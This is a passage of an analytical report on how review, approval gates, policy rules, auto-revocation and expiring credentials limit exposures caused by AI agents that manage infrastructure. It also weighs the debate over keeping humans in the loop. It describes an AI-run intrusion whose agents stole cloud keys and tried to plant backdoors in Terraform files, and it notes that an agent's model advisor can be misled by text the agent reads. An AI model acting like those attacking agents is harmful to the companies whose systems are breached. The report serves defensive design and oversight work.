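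| 6 or more | always, in the long run | keeps growing | keeps growing |

Doubling a team's output can therefore delay review enough to make compromise much more likely, even if everyone is as careful as before. If a team goes from 2.75 changes an hour to 5.5, each change takes six and a half times as long to get through review, and the chance that an exposed database is compromised rises from 3.5% to 19%. If its error rate stays the same, the team also creates twice as many exposures, so the number of compromised databases would rise about elevenfold.

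If a team doubles its output from three changes an hour to six, changes arrive on average as fast as the reviewer can check them. The reviewer can't make up the time spent idle when few changes arrive, so the backlog tends to grow. At seven changes an hour, it grows by about one an hour. By the end of a 40-hour week, a new change would have about 40 others ahead of it and wait nearly seven hours.

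To keep the risk for Postgres at 5%, the reviewer could accept at most about 3.8 changes an hour and would be idle more than a third of the time. For SSH, the risk exceeds 5% at any workload, because the ten minutes needed for the review alone carry a risk of slightly more than 5%. These figures also assume that somebody is reviewing day and night. A Postgres port left open from six in the evening until nine the next morning has an 83% chance of being compromised.

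Uneven review times make the queue longer, because one difficult change holds up everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

wait = (busy share / idle share) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time.

Here c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean, so it is higher when review times vary more. The exponential case has c² = 1. In an example from the paper, c² is 0.10 for work done by hand and 1.25 for AI-assisted work. The AI-assisted figure is higher because most AI drafts need only a quick check, but a few contain errors that cause long repairs later. If 5.5 changes arrive each hour and each takes an average of ten minutes of work, a change would take about 70 minutes to get through review when c² is 0.10 and 134 minutes when it is 1.25.

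Larger changes also add to the load. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 while output doubled. If reading time grew in proportion, a reviewer who used to clear six changes an hour would clear only 3.4. With three changes still arriving every hour, each would take about two and a quarter hours to get through review instead of 20 minutes.

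Overloaded reviewers may respond by reading less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model this is rational, because time spent on one draft delays all the others. A reviewer checks a draft only if its estimated chance of containing an error is above a threshold, and the threshold rises with congestion. In one example, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer lets more of them through unchecked.

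The records are consistent with this but don't prove it. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed level. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that people reviewed less than 30% of the pull requests from contributors it calls "fleet operators", compared with about 50% in early 2024.

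Skimming changes keeps the review queue short but can make a compromise more likely. If a careful reviewer on the team with 5.5 changes an hour takes two hours and misses 30% of exposures, the chance of compromise for Postgres is 43%. If the reviewer instead skims, finishes in 18 minutes and misses half, the chance is 52%. For SSH, skimming does slightly better (55%, against 58% for careful review) because attackers break in sooner.

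A company can also limit how many changes reach its reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output, shows that a cap on reviewers' hours protects the quality of review but doesn't by itself prevent an endless backlog. If the work submitted grows at a steady rate and the reviewers' capacity doesn't grow, the share they examine must shrink at the same rate. A company whose output doubled every year would have to halve that share every year.

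### Why leaked keys need a different model

The exponential model fits leaked keys badly because it allows an attack in the first second. With a mean of eight minutes, about the typical time of a first visit in the Codatus experiment, it predicts that more than half of the first uses come before minute 6, but nobody used a key that early.

A better model starts with a quiet period of six minutes, followed by an exponential wait with a mean of two. Among keys that somebody will eventually use, the chance of a first use before the owner revokes the key is then:

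| Key revoked after | With a quiet period | Exponential model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0% | 12% |
| 10 minutes | 86% | 71% |

For an open port, acting after ten minutes instead of one raises the risk gradually, but for a key leaked on GitHub, the delay changes what the owner has to do. An owner who revokes the key after one minute has probably done so before anyone copied it. After ten minutes somebody has probably tried the key, so the owner has to search the logs as well as revoke it.

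Acting slightly faster therefore helps a lot near the six-minute mark and very little elsewhere. Revoking the key after one hour instead of four would prevent almost no first uses, although it would give a thief less time to use it. The reviewer in the queue example, who averages ten minutes per change, would finish within six minutes only 45% of the time, even with no other changes waiting.

The quiet period is not guaranteed. Somebody abused one of Comparitech's keys within a minute, and the period could disappear if GitHub sped up its public feed or collectors found another source.

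AWS may also step in too late. In the Codatus experiment, it automatically restricted the keys 4.5 to 9 hours after they became public, long after the typical first use.

### Which assumptions could change the result

Attacks come in bursts. *Characterizing Honeypot-Captured Cyber Attacks* (Zhan, Xu and Xu, 2016) tested this on 166 decoy addresses over 220 days in 2010 and 2011. If attacks arrived at random at a steady rate, the variance of the hourly count would equal its mean. The variance was at least 3.5 times the mean in all 830 records, and busy periods tended to persist in about 70% of the records.

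SSH may fit the model better than other services do. Haikal, Hammad and Ismail (2025), in *Characterizing Large-Scale Adversarial Activities Through Large-Scale Honey-Nets*, recorded 60.3 million events in 24 days and saw surges in web traffic but steadier activity on SSH. *Descriptor* (2026), which covers 72 hours of attacks on cloud decoys, likewise reports uniform probing of Cowrie, a decoy that imitates SSH, and short bursts against another decoy program. However, these studies count connections, few of which lead to a compromise.

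Waves of attacks make early compromise more likely. Suppose that half of all Postgres exposures begin during a wave, when the mean time to compromise is 60 minutes, and half during a lull, when the mean is 962 minutes. The overall mean is still 511 minutes, but the chance of compromise within 15 minutes rises from 3% to 12%. The model's prediction for the share of all Unit 42 decoys compromised within 24 hours would fall only from 82% to 80%, so the published totals can't rule out such waves. Even at 12%, a reviewer who misses 30% of exposures would allow more compromises through mistakes than through delay.

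Waves can also hit many systems at once, as when one attacker hit nearly all of the Postgres decoys. Suppose a company has ten such databases open for 15 minutes. If attacks are independent, it has about a 25% chance of losing at least one. If the databases can only be lost together in a single sweep, it has a 3% chance of losing all ten. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a sweep makes losses rarer and larger.

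*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) models another kind of clustering with a Hawkes process, in which each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely. This clustering may hardly affect the first break-in, because a newly opened port has no earlier attacks to raise the rate, so the wait for the first attack can still be exponential. The clustering could also explain why later SSH compromises came faster than the first.

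An address that attackers already watch is riskier. Izhikevich and colleagues found up to 2.8 times as much malicious SSH traffic on listed services. If compromises also became 2.8 times as frequent, the mean time to compromise for SSH would fall from 184 minutes to 66, and the chance of compromise within 15 minutes would rise from 8% to 20%. However, Unit 42's cloud addresses may already have been listed, in which case the table overstates the risk to an unlisted address. The risk also depends on chance. In one network of 256 addresses, thousands of machines from the Tsunami botnet attacked only one address.

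Decoys are easier to break into than most real systems. If outsiders could exploit only one in five real exposures, every probability of compromise above would fall to a fifth of its value, whether review came before or after the change. The comparison between speed and accuracy would stay the same, but expensive review would be harder to justify.

The model also counts every compromise as equally bad. If damage instead grows steadily while an intruder is inside, the useful quantity is the average time that intruders have before the port closes, counting zero when nobody gets in:

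r − m × (1 − exp(−r/m)).

For Postgres, the intruder's average time is 13 seconds with a 15-minute review, 48 minutes with a four-hour review, and 16 hours with a 24-hour review. Going from a 15-minute to a four-hour review raises the chance of compromise 13-fold but the intruder's average time more than 200-fold, so review speed matters more than the first table suggests. Missed exposures also matter more than that table suggests. If the reviewer misses 30% of exposures and those stay open for a month, they add about nine days to the average.

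That calculation works only if closing the port removes the intruder. Unit 42 notes that attackers often delete backdoors left by rival groups, which means intruders commonly install them. An intruder with a backdoor keeps access after the port is closed, so a reviewer who acts one minute after the break-in may do little better than one who acts the next morning.

Intruders can then go unnoticed for a long time. Farhang and Grossklags examined 1,795 publicly reported cases of hacking or malware. Only 150 gave an exact time to discovery, which averaged 198 days. Four of those also gave an exact time for the theft of data, and in all four the data was stolen before the victim noticed. Publicly reported cases are probably worse than average, but it is still risky to count on a late reviewer to limit the damage.

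The result for prompt review would not hold if attackers were much faster. With a 15-minute review and 30% of exposures missed, the review is as likely to come too late as to miss the exposure when the mean time to compromise falls to 42 minutes. To reach that point, attackers would have to become about twelve times faster for Postgres and 4.4 times faster for SSH. An AI server without a login may already be past it, because the first visitor can use the server without guessing a password. If the mean were ten minutes, a review 15 minutes after the change would come too late 78% of the time, and even a reviewer who recognised every exposure would need to see the change before it went live.

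## Oversight that does not depend on a fast reviewer

A company doesn't have to review changes faster than attackers can exploit them if it makes the reviewer's speed matter less. It can hold a risky change until somebody approves it, or have a program refuse the change outright. Once a change is live, a program can close the exposure without waiting for a person, or the access can expire automatically. Each of these measures has a drawback, usually a delay or an outage, and none catches every mistake.

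### Approval tied to one exact change

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, sets out a detailed design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. The agent sends every request to a gateway, a program that passes the request on, refuses it, or holds it for a person. The outcome depends on the kind of request and on where it would take effect. (Staging is a rehearsal copy of the live system, and production is the live system itself.)

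| Request | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | Goes ahead, and a person receives a notice | Waits for approval |
| Delete something | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Refused |

When the gateway holds a request, the reviewer sees who made it, the reason, the exact settings, and a preview of what would change. An approval covers only that request. The gateway calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the request does, and stores it with the approval. If the agent later asked for a wider range of addresses, the hash would not match and a person would have to review the new request. Approvals also expire, so nobody can use one months later for a purpose the reviewer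 has forgotten.

The hash keeps the approved request from changing, but the system around it can still change. Suppose a reviewer approves a firewall rule on Monday, when the security group contains one web server, and the agent applies it on Wednesday, after a colleague has added a database to the group. The rule is the one the reviewer saw, but it now exposes the database. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with agents that work by clicking on a screen, where the screen can change even in the short time between the agent's last look and its click. Approvals that expire after an hour rather than a week leave less time for such changes.

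These tiers would probably not have stopped the mistake in the invented story. The agent opened a port on a test database, which most companies would class as development, where changes go ahead automatically. Sorting requests by environment makes sense for outages, because few customers notice when a test system breaks. But a scanner that tries every address will try test machines too, and a test database may hold a copy of real data. A company that adopts these tiers therefore also needs a rule that any change opening access from the internet waits for approval in every environment.

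A program can apply that rule without understanding the change, since it only has to check whether the new range is 0.0.0.0/0 or almost as wide. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed rules like this to decide which requests need a person. AWS would let a language model advise on the risk but not decide it, because a model that reads the same material as the agent could be misled by the same text.

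AWS also warns that reviewers who have to approve everything start approving without looking. Requiring approval only for changes that open access from the internet would reduce the load considerably. If a team makes 100 changes a day and two of them open such access, the reviewer could spend half an hour on each of the two. For routine work, AWS allows standing approvals, in which a person approves a pattern once and later requests that fit it go through. A reasonable pattern is "This agent may open port 443 on the public web servers." A broader one, such as "This agent may edit firewall rules," would have let the change to the test database through.

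The main drawback is the wait. In the story, the contractor would have been locked out until a colleague looked at the request, perhaps until the next morning. AWS recommends a time limit after which the request passes to another reviewer or, usually, fails. Failing is a safe default for a request to open a port, but if an agent notices at midnight that a database is exposed and asks for permission to remove the rule, a failed request leaves the port open. Closing access should therefore need less approval than opening it, even though both are edits to the same firewall.

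There is little evidence of how well such designs work. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and proposes experiments for others to run. The best real example comes from the AI-run intrusion of September 2026 that Unit 42 investigated. The attacker's agents took control of the company's secrets store and abused its automatic build system to steal cloud keys. They then tried to plant backdoors in the company's Terraform files, but branch protection stopped them. This setting blocks edits to the main copy of the files unless they meet certain conditions, such as approval by a second person.

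Branch protection blocked the attempt without any reviewer having to respond in time, but it guarded only the files. The agents had other ways back in that didn't require editing those files, such as SSH keys, cloud identities and small programs that run on demand. One blocked attempt also doesn't show how often branch protection works. Unit 42 still recommends it for every repository of infrastructure code, along with mandatory review by more than one person.

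Holding a change for approval doesn't help if the approver can't judge it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes a programme, reported by ProPublica in 2025, in which Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. To satisfy rules about foreign access, American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' changes for them. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand what they were entering. An attacker's speed didn't matter, because a person had to enter each change before it took effect, but the delay added very little safety. Reviewers of AI agents could end up in the same position if the agents' work becomes too difficult for them to follow.

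### Rules that refuse an exposure whoever asks

A rule that blocks certain changes needs no reviewer. Podala Narasimha's design enforces such rules in both the gateway and the cluster's API server, which handles every change to the cluster. If somebody configures the gateway wrongly, the API server still blocks the forbidden changes. In the sample rules, agents may not delete running programs, reduce them to zero copies, or alter the parts of the cluster that control it.

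The sample rules apply only to agents, but a company can also apply rules to everyone. Google Cloud has baseline rules for an entire organisation. One of them restricts sharing to the organisation's own members, so neither an agent nor a senior engineer can give an outside contractor access.

These rules are easiest to introduce before anyone depends on the settings they forbid. De Burgh and Kapoor (2024) announced in *Introducing stronger default Org Policies for our customers* that Google Cloud would switch on several rules automatically for new customers. One prevents users from creating long-lived keys for programs, so there is no such key to leak. Google did not apply the change to existing customers, presumably because the rules could have broken systems already running. New customers can relax the rules, but Google advises them to make exceptions as narrow as possible.

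De Burgh and Kapoor don't say how many exposures they expected the new defaults to prevent, and nobody seems to have compared similar companies with and without them. The clearest measurement of a default's effect is ramimac.me's small test on GitLab, where detection of leaked secrets is off unless the owner turns it on. With detection off, a working AWS key stayed in a public repository for a week and neither GitLab nor AWS reacted. With detection on, AWS restricted a key within 22 seconds. One key in each condition would normally be too few to support a conclusion, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

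A larger comparison by Truffle Security supports this. It found that owners or providers were about four times as likely to have revoked AWS keys leaked on GitHub as those leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket. Truffle Security credits GitHub's programme, which covers every public commit and reports leaked secrets to the companies that issued them. But thieves also try keys leaked on GitHub much more often, which may prompt more owners to revoke them and so explain some of the difference.

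Default protections work only if people leave them on. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the contractor behind the CISA leak had switched off GitHub's defaults. Tens of thousands of OpenClaw users had also overridden theirs. An organisation can avoid this weakness by setting a rule that neither the agent nor the engineer can change alone. However, anyone with a legitimate need for an exception then has to ask for one, so those cases still require approval.

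A rule can't establish whether an exposure is intended. Almost no database needs to accept connections from the whole internet, so a company can refuse 0.0.0.0/0 on port 5432 with few exceptions. But port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic, is open to everyone on any public website. The applications built with Lovable that exposed personal data were public websites whose databases let the wrong people read rows, so a firewall rule would have passed all of them. It would also pass a narrow address range belonging to the wrong company. Podala Narasimha concedes that policy "cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise" and leaves that judgement to people.

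Someone also has to keep the rules consistent. Podala Narasimha's table lets an agent make changes in development automatically. But the sample gateway rules allow restarts and similar changes only in production, after approval, and deny anything not listed, so they would block the same restart in development. The samples are only illustrations, and this inconsistency errs on the safe side. In a company with hundreds of rules, others could allow changes that should be blocked, and a port might be open before anyone noticed.

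### Closing an exposure without waiting for a person

After a leak is detected, someone still has to respond, and that person may be asleep. In July, GitHub (2026) introduced a service that finds a company's secrets in any public content on GitHub and attributes them to the company in real time. It might have helped with the CISA leak, which was in a repository that a contractor had created. But the service only reports the secret, and CISA took two days to revoke its AWS keys after the repository went offline.

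Truffle Security removed the person from that step. It wrote a small program that runs whenever somebody uploads a change to a repository, searches the change for working GitHub tokens, and sends GitHub a request to revoke any it finds. In a demonstration, the company uploaded a token to GitHub while a script used the same token every half second. The token stopped working 12 seconds after the upload, whereas the fastest attacker Comparitech recorded took about a minute.

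The twelve-second figure comes from one demonstration, which used a type of token that GitHub can revoke on request. Not every company that issues credentials lets a program revoke them. The program also has to be installed in the repository where the leak happens, and the people most likely to leak a key may not be the ones who install it. Where a company can use this method, the reviewer's speed hardly matters. The remaining risk is that revoking the token disrupts something important that was using it.

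AWS takes a more cautious approach. When it learns of a leaked key, it attaches a quarantine policy, a list of requests that the key's user may no longer make, and leaves the key working. AWS explains that disabling the key entirely could disrupt its customers' live systems. It also notifies the owner by email and opens a support case. The quarantine has arrived at very different speeds:

| Test | What the tester did | Quarantine | First use by an outsider |
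|---|---|---|---|
| ramimac.me, 2024 | Uploaded a key to GitLab, with detection on | 22 seconds | None reported |
| Hercz, 2023 | Uploaded a key to GitHub | 67 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Unit 42's EleKtra-Leak experiment, 2023 | Uploaded a key to GitHub | Within 2 minutes | About 4 to 6 minutes |
| Codatus, 2026 | Made existing GitHub repositories public | 4.5 to 9 hours | 6 minutes |

The delay in the slow result probably came after GitHub had detected the keys, either before its report reached AWS or before AWS acted on it. Codatus found that AWS quarantined even the keys in repositories that had been public for only 60 seconds. Those repositories had been private again for hours by then, so GitHub must have found the keys during that minute or soon afterwards. In the three fast tests, somebody uploaded a new change, whereas Codatus made old repositories public, and the two events may well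 go through different queues. An owner who relies on the quarantine can't know in advance how fast it will be.

In the second test, AWS quarantined the key 13 seconds before the outsider first used it. The outsider still made a series of requests, which Hercz, in *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, attributes to the time a new policy takes to spread through AWS's systems. Such a delay exists, but the one request that Hercz prints in full isn't evidence of it. That request was for a list of security certificates, which the quarantine didn't forbid at the time, and it failed only because Hercz had given the key almost no permissions. If the key had been allowed to list certificates, the request would have succeeded however quickly the quarantine took effect.

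The quarantine has become stricter since then. The version that Hercz saw let a thief read files from storage buckets and run AI models at the owner's expense. The version that AWS published in 2024 and last edited in March 2026 blocks about a hundred kinds of request, including both of those, starting new machines and creating new keys. But AWS writes that its aim is to limit fraud that leads to unauthorised charges without affecting existing resources, so the list leaves out a lot, such as adding a firewall rule. A thief could still use a quarantined key to open the test database's port if the key had permission to change firewall rules.

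The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* summarises a longer list of gaps in the quarantine policy by Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs. Quinn argues that a thief with a quarantined key could still take on other roles in the account, run commands on machines already running, and switch off the account's activity log, if the key's original permissions allowed it. This is one expert's reading of the policy, not a record of attacks. Even so, it shows that an owner can't treat a quarantined key as revoked.

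Apparently, the quarantine also can't restrict root keys. AWS attaches the policy to users, groups and roles within an account, but a root key belongs to the account itself. Nobody can limit what a root key may do, so only revoking it helps. Of the 64,024 leaked keys that Truffle Security verified, it classified 10,625, or about one in six, as root keys.

Google chose the opposite default. Liu and Martucci (2024), in *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*, announced that from June 2024 Google Cloud would disable the keys that programs use as soon as it found them in public. Customers can instead have Google wait until somebody abuses the key. Liu and Martucci acknowledge that disabling keys may interrupt live systems and ask customers to weigh that before deciding. Google's default therefore risks some outages to prevent damage from leaked keys, whereas AWS makes the reverse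 trade. Neither company has published figures showing which default harms customers less.

For a leaked key, Google's choice is easier to defend. Somebody who finds a working key in a public repository can be almost certain that it is a mistake, and the owner will have to replace it in any case. With firewall rules, a program is much more likely to close something that was meant to be open. Suppose that one change in a thousand creates an exposure, and that a program recognises 95% of exposures but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless changes. Out of 10,000 changes, it would close

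0.95 × 10 ≈ 9.5 real exposures and 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100 harmless ones.

More than 90% of closures would be wrong, and each might cut off customers or a colleague. A team that made 100 changes a day would have about one such interruption a day and would probably soon switch the program off.

The same program would make far fewer wrong closures if it only checked changes that open access from the internet. If there are 200 of those among the 10,000, including all ten exposures, it would wrongly close only about two. A company can also run the check before a change takes effect, when a false alarm delays the work but doesn't interrupt anything. That is a good reason to refuse or hold changes when possible and to keep automatic closing for exposures that get through.

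### Access that ends by itself

AWS recommends that programs use roles instead of long-lived access keys, because roles provide temporary credentials and replace them automatically. Podala Narasimha goes further for agents by keeping credentials in the programs that carry out an agent's requests. The agent never sees the credentials, so it can't copy them into a public file.

Temporary credentials do more to limit how long a thief can use a leaked credential than to prevent its first use. Suppose an agent publishes a one-hour credential on GitHub at a random moment in its life, and collectors take six minutes to try it. The credential would expire before they tried it 10% of the time (6/60). With a 15-minute credential, that would rise to 40%. Otherwise, the thief would have less than an hour to use the first credential or less than nine minutes to use the second, instead of the years a long-lived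 credential might allow. Hourly rotation made no difference in Clutch's experiment, but Clutch also leaked each replacement, which an agent has no reason to do if it never handles the credentials.

An open port can have an expiry time too. If the agent's rule had expired after an hour, the port in the story would have closed at 15:02, after the first scan but before the break-in at 16:12. Under the exponential model with Unit 42's average for Postgres, a one-hour exposure has about an 11% chance of ending in a compromise, compared with 90% for the time the port actually stayed open. But if the contractor needed access for an eight-hour working day, the chance would be 61%. Expiry protects a company from forgotten rules, but a rule that is too wide is still dangerous while somebody is using it. Expiry also annoys the people whose access lapses, and if they respond by renewing everything automatically,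 it no longer protects the company.

Expiry can't undo what has already happened. A temporary exposure is safe only if it ends before somebody copies what it reveals.

Automatic rollback is the least suitable of these methods for exposures, although it works well for other faults. Podala Narasimha suggests sending changes through GitOps, in which a program applies the configuration stored in a repository that also keeps earlier versions. If a change makes a website fail, the company can return to the previous version. The program can also reverse changes made directly on the running system, so a port opened by hand might close within minutes. But if the configuration file opens the port by mistake, the program will keep it open.

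Rollback also needs a signal that something is wrong, and companies usually monitor for errors and slow responses, which an open port rarely causes. To trigger a rollback for an open port, a company would have to test from outside after each change whether a stranger can reach anything new.

Podala Narasimha's design includes two more safeguards that act on the agent itself. A circuit breaker stops an agent that keeps failing to repair the same thing and passes the problem to a person. A kill switch withdraws the agent's identity and cuts its connections in one rehearsed step. Both are useful when an agent is doing damage, such as restarting a service over and over while the real fault is elsewhere, but neither closes a port the agent has already opened. If somebody had stopped the agent in the story at 14:05, three minutes after it opened the database, the attacker would still have got in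 at 16:12.

### Are people too slow to be in the loop?

Some security leaders want people to stop supervising individual actions. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports on a security conference in March 2026. Francis deSousa, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, said there that a person in the loop was too slow for much of the defence against AI-run attacks. He said a breach could now take as little as thirty seconds and only AI could respond in time. Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's security chief, said PayPal already acts without a person in the loop when it is certain that a pattern of activity is harmful. Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, said a person in the loop was not a long-term solution and wanted people to supervise the overall process instead.

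Thirty seconds is the fastest case, not a typical one, and Google sells the kind of defence that deSousa recommends. DeSousa's conclusion still seems right for a leaked key. Once a thief has read the key, nobody can read an alert, understand it and revoke the key before the thief uses it. A person often has time to act when the target is a weakly protected Postgres database like Unit 42's decoys.

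Policy makers insist on human control. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Singapore's government framework for AI agents asks organisations to define when a person must approve an action, such as when the stakes are high or the action is irreversible. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, including by stopping them and overriding or reversing their output.

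Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two sides are talking about different decisions. DeSousa and Khalfan were talking about responding to an attack, which usually means blocking an address, disabling a key or disconnecting a machine. These actions take access away, and a person can normally restore it later. The policy makers are mainly concerned with what an AI system may do in the first place. A company can let a program disable leaked keys automatically, which would satisfy deSousa, and still require a person to approve every new opening to the internet, which would satisfy Singapore's framework on that point.

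None of the three official positions asks for a person to approve every action, and the UK's is too general to settle anything about firewall rules. The EU's duty may not apply. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the Act doesn't define "agent" and that its requirements depend on how a system is used. In their table of common uses, agents that write code and manage infrastructure have to meet transparency rules and sometimes the EU's law on the security of digital products, but they are not listed as high-risk. An agent that served as a safety component of critical infrastructure could be high-risk. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had given no specific guidance on agents, so a company would have to classify its own.

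"Irreversible" is also harder to apply than it sounds. One edit can close an open port, so a company that follows Singapore's framework literally might not require approval to open one. But an intruder may copy data before the port is closed, and nobody can undo that. A better test is whether someone could still reverse the consequences by the time a reviewer is likely to look. By that test, opening a database to the internet on a Friday evening counts as irreversible, as a deletion does.

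The Cipher Brief article comes close to combining the two positions. It argues that a person who merely signs off on a machine's decisions adds delay without adding safety. It recommends either slowing the system down until the person can properly check it, or admitting that the system is autonomous and designing the safeguards accordingly. It also recommends treating reversible and irreversible actions differently. The article is mainly about warfare and cyberattacks between states, but the same choice applies equally to a reviewer who has forty firewall edits to approve by the end of the day.

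The one real disagreement is about authorising changes. At the conference, Dave Aitel of OpenAI predicted that within a year people would no longer review individual pull requests, because it wastes their time and holds everything up. Aitel compared such reviews to checking the inner workings of a calculator. For infrastructure code, the pull request is often the only point where a person can stop a change before it goes live, so ending these reviews would remove the approval that Unit 42 wants to make mandatory.

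The evidence on reviewers gives Aitel some support. In Anthropic's study, an automatic classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than professional testers did. If review is meant to catch dangerous commands, a program may already do it better. But the comparison with a calculator doesn't hold for access rules because, unlike a calculator's answer, the right firewall rule depends on who the contractor is, what the database holds, and whether anybody agreed to open it. In the story, the agent didn't know the contractor's address, and a second AI reading the same pull request wouldn't have known it either, so somebody had to ask the contractor.
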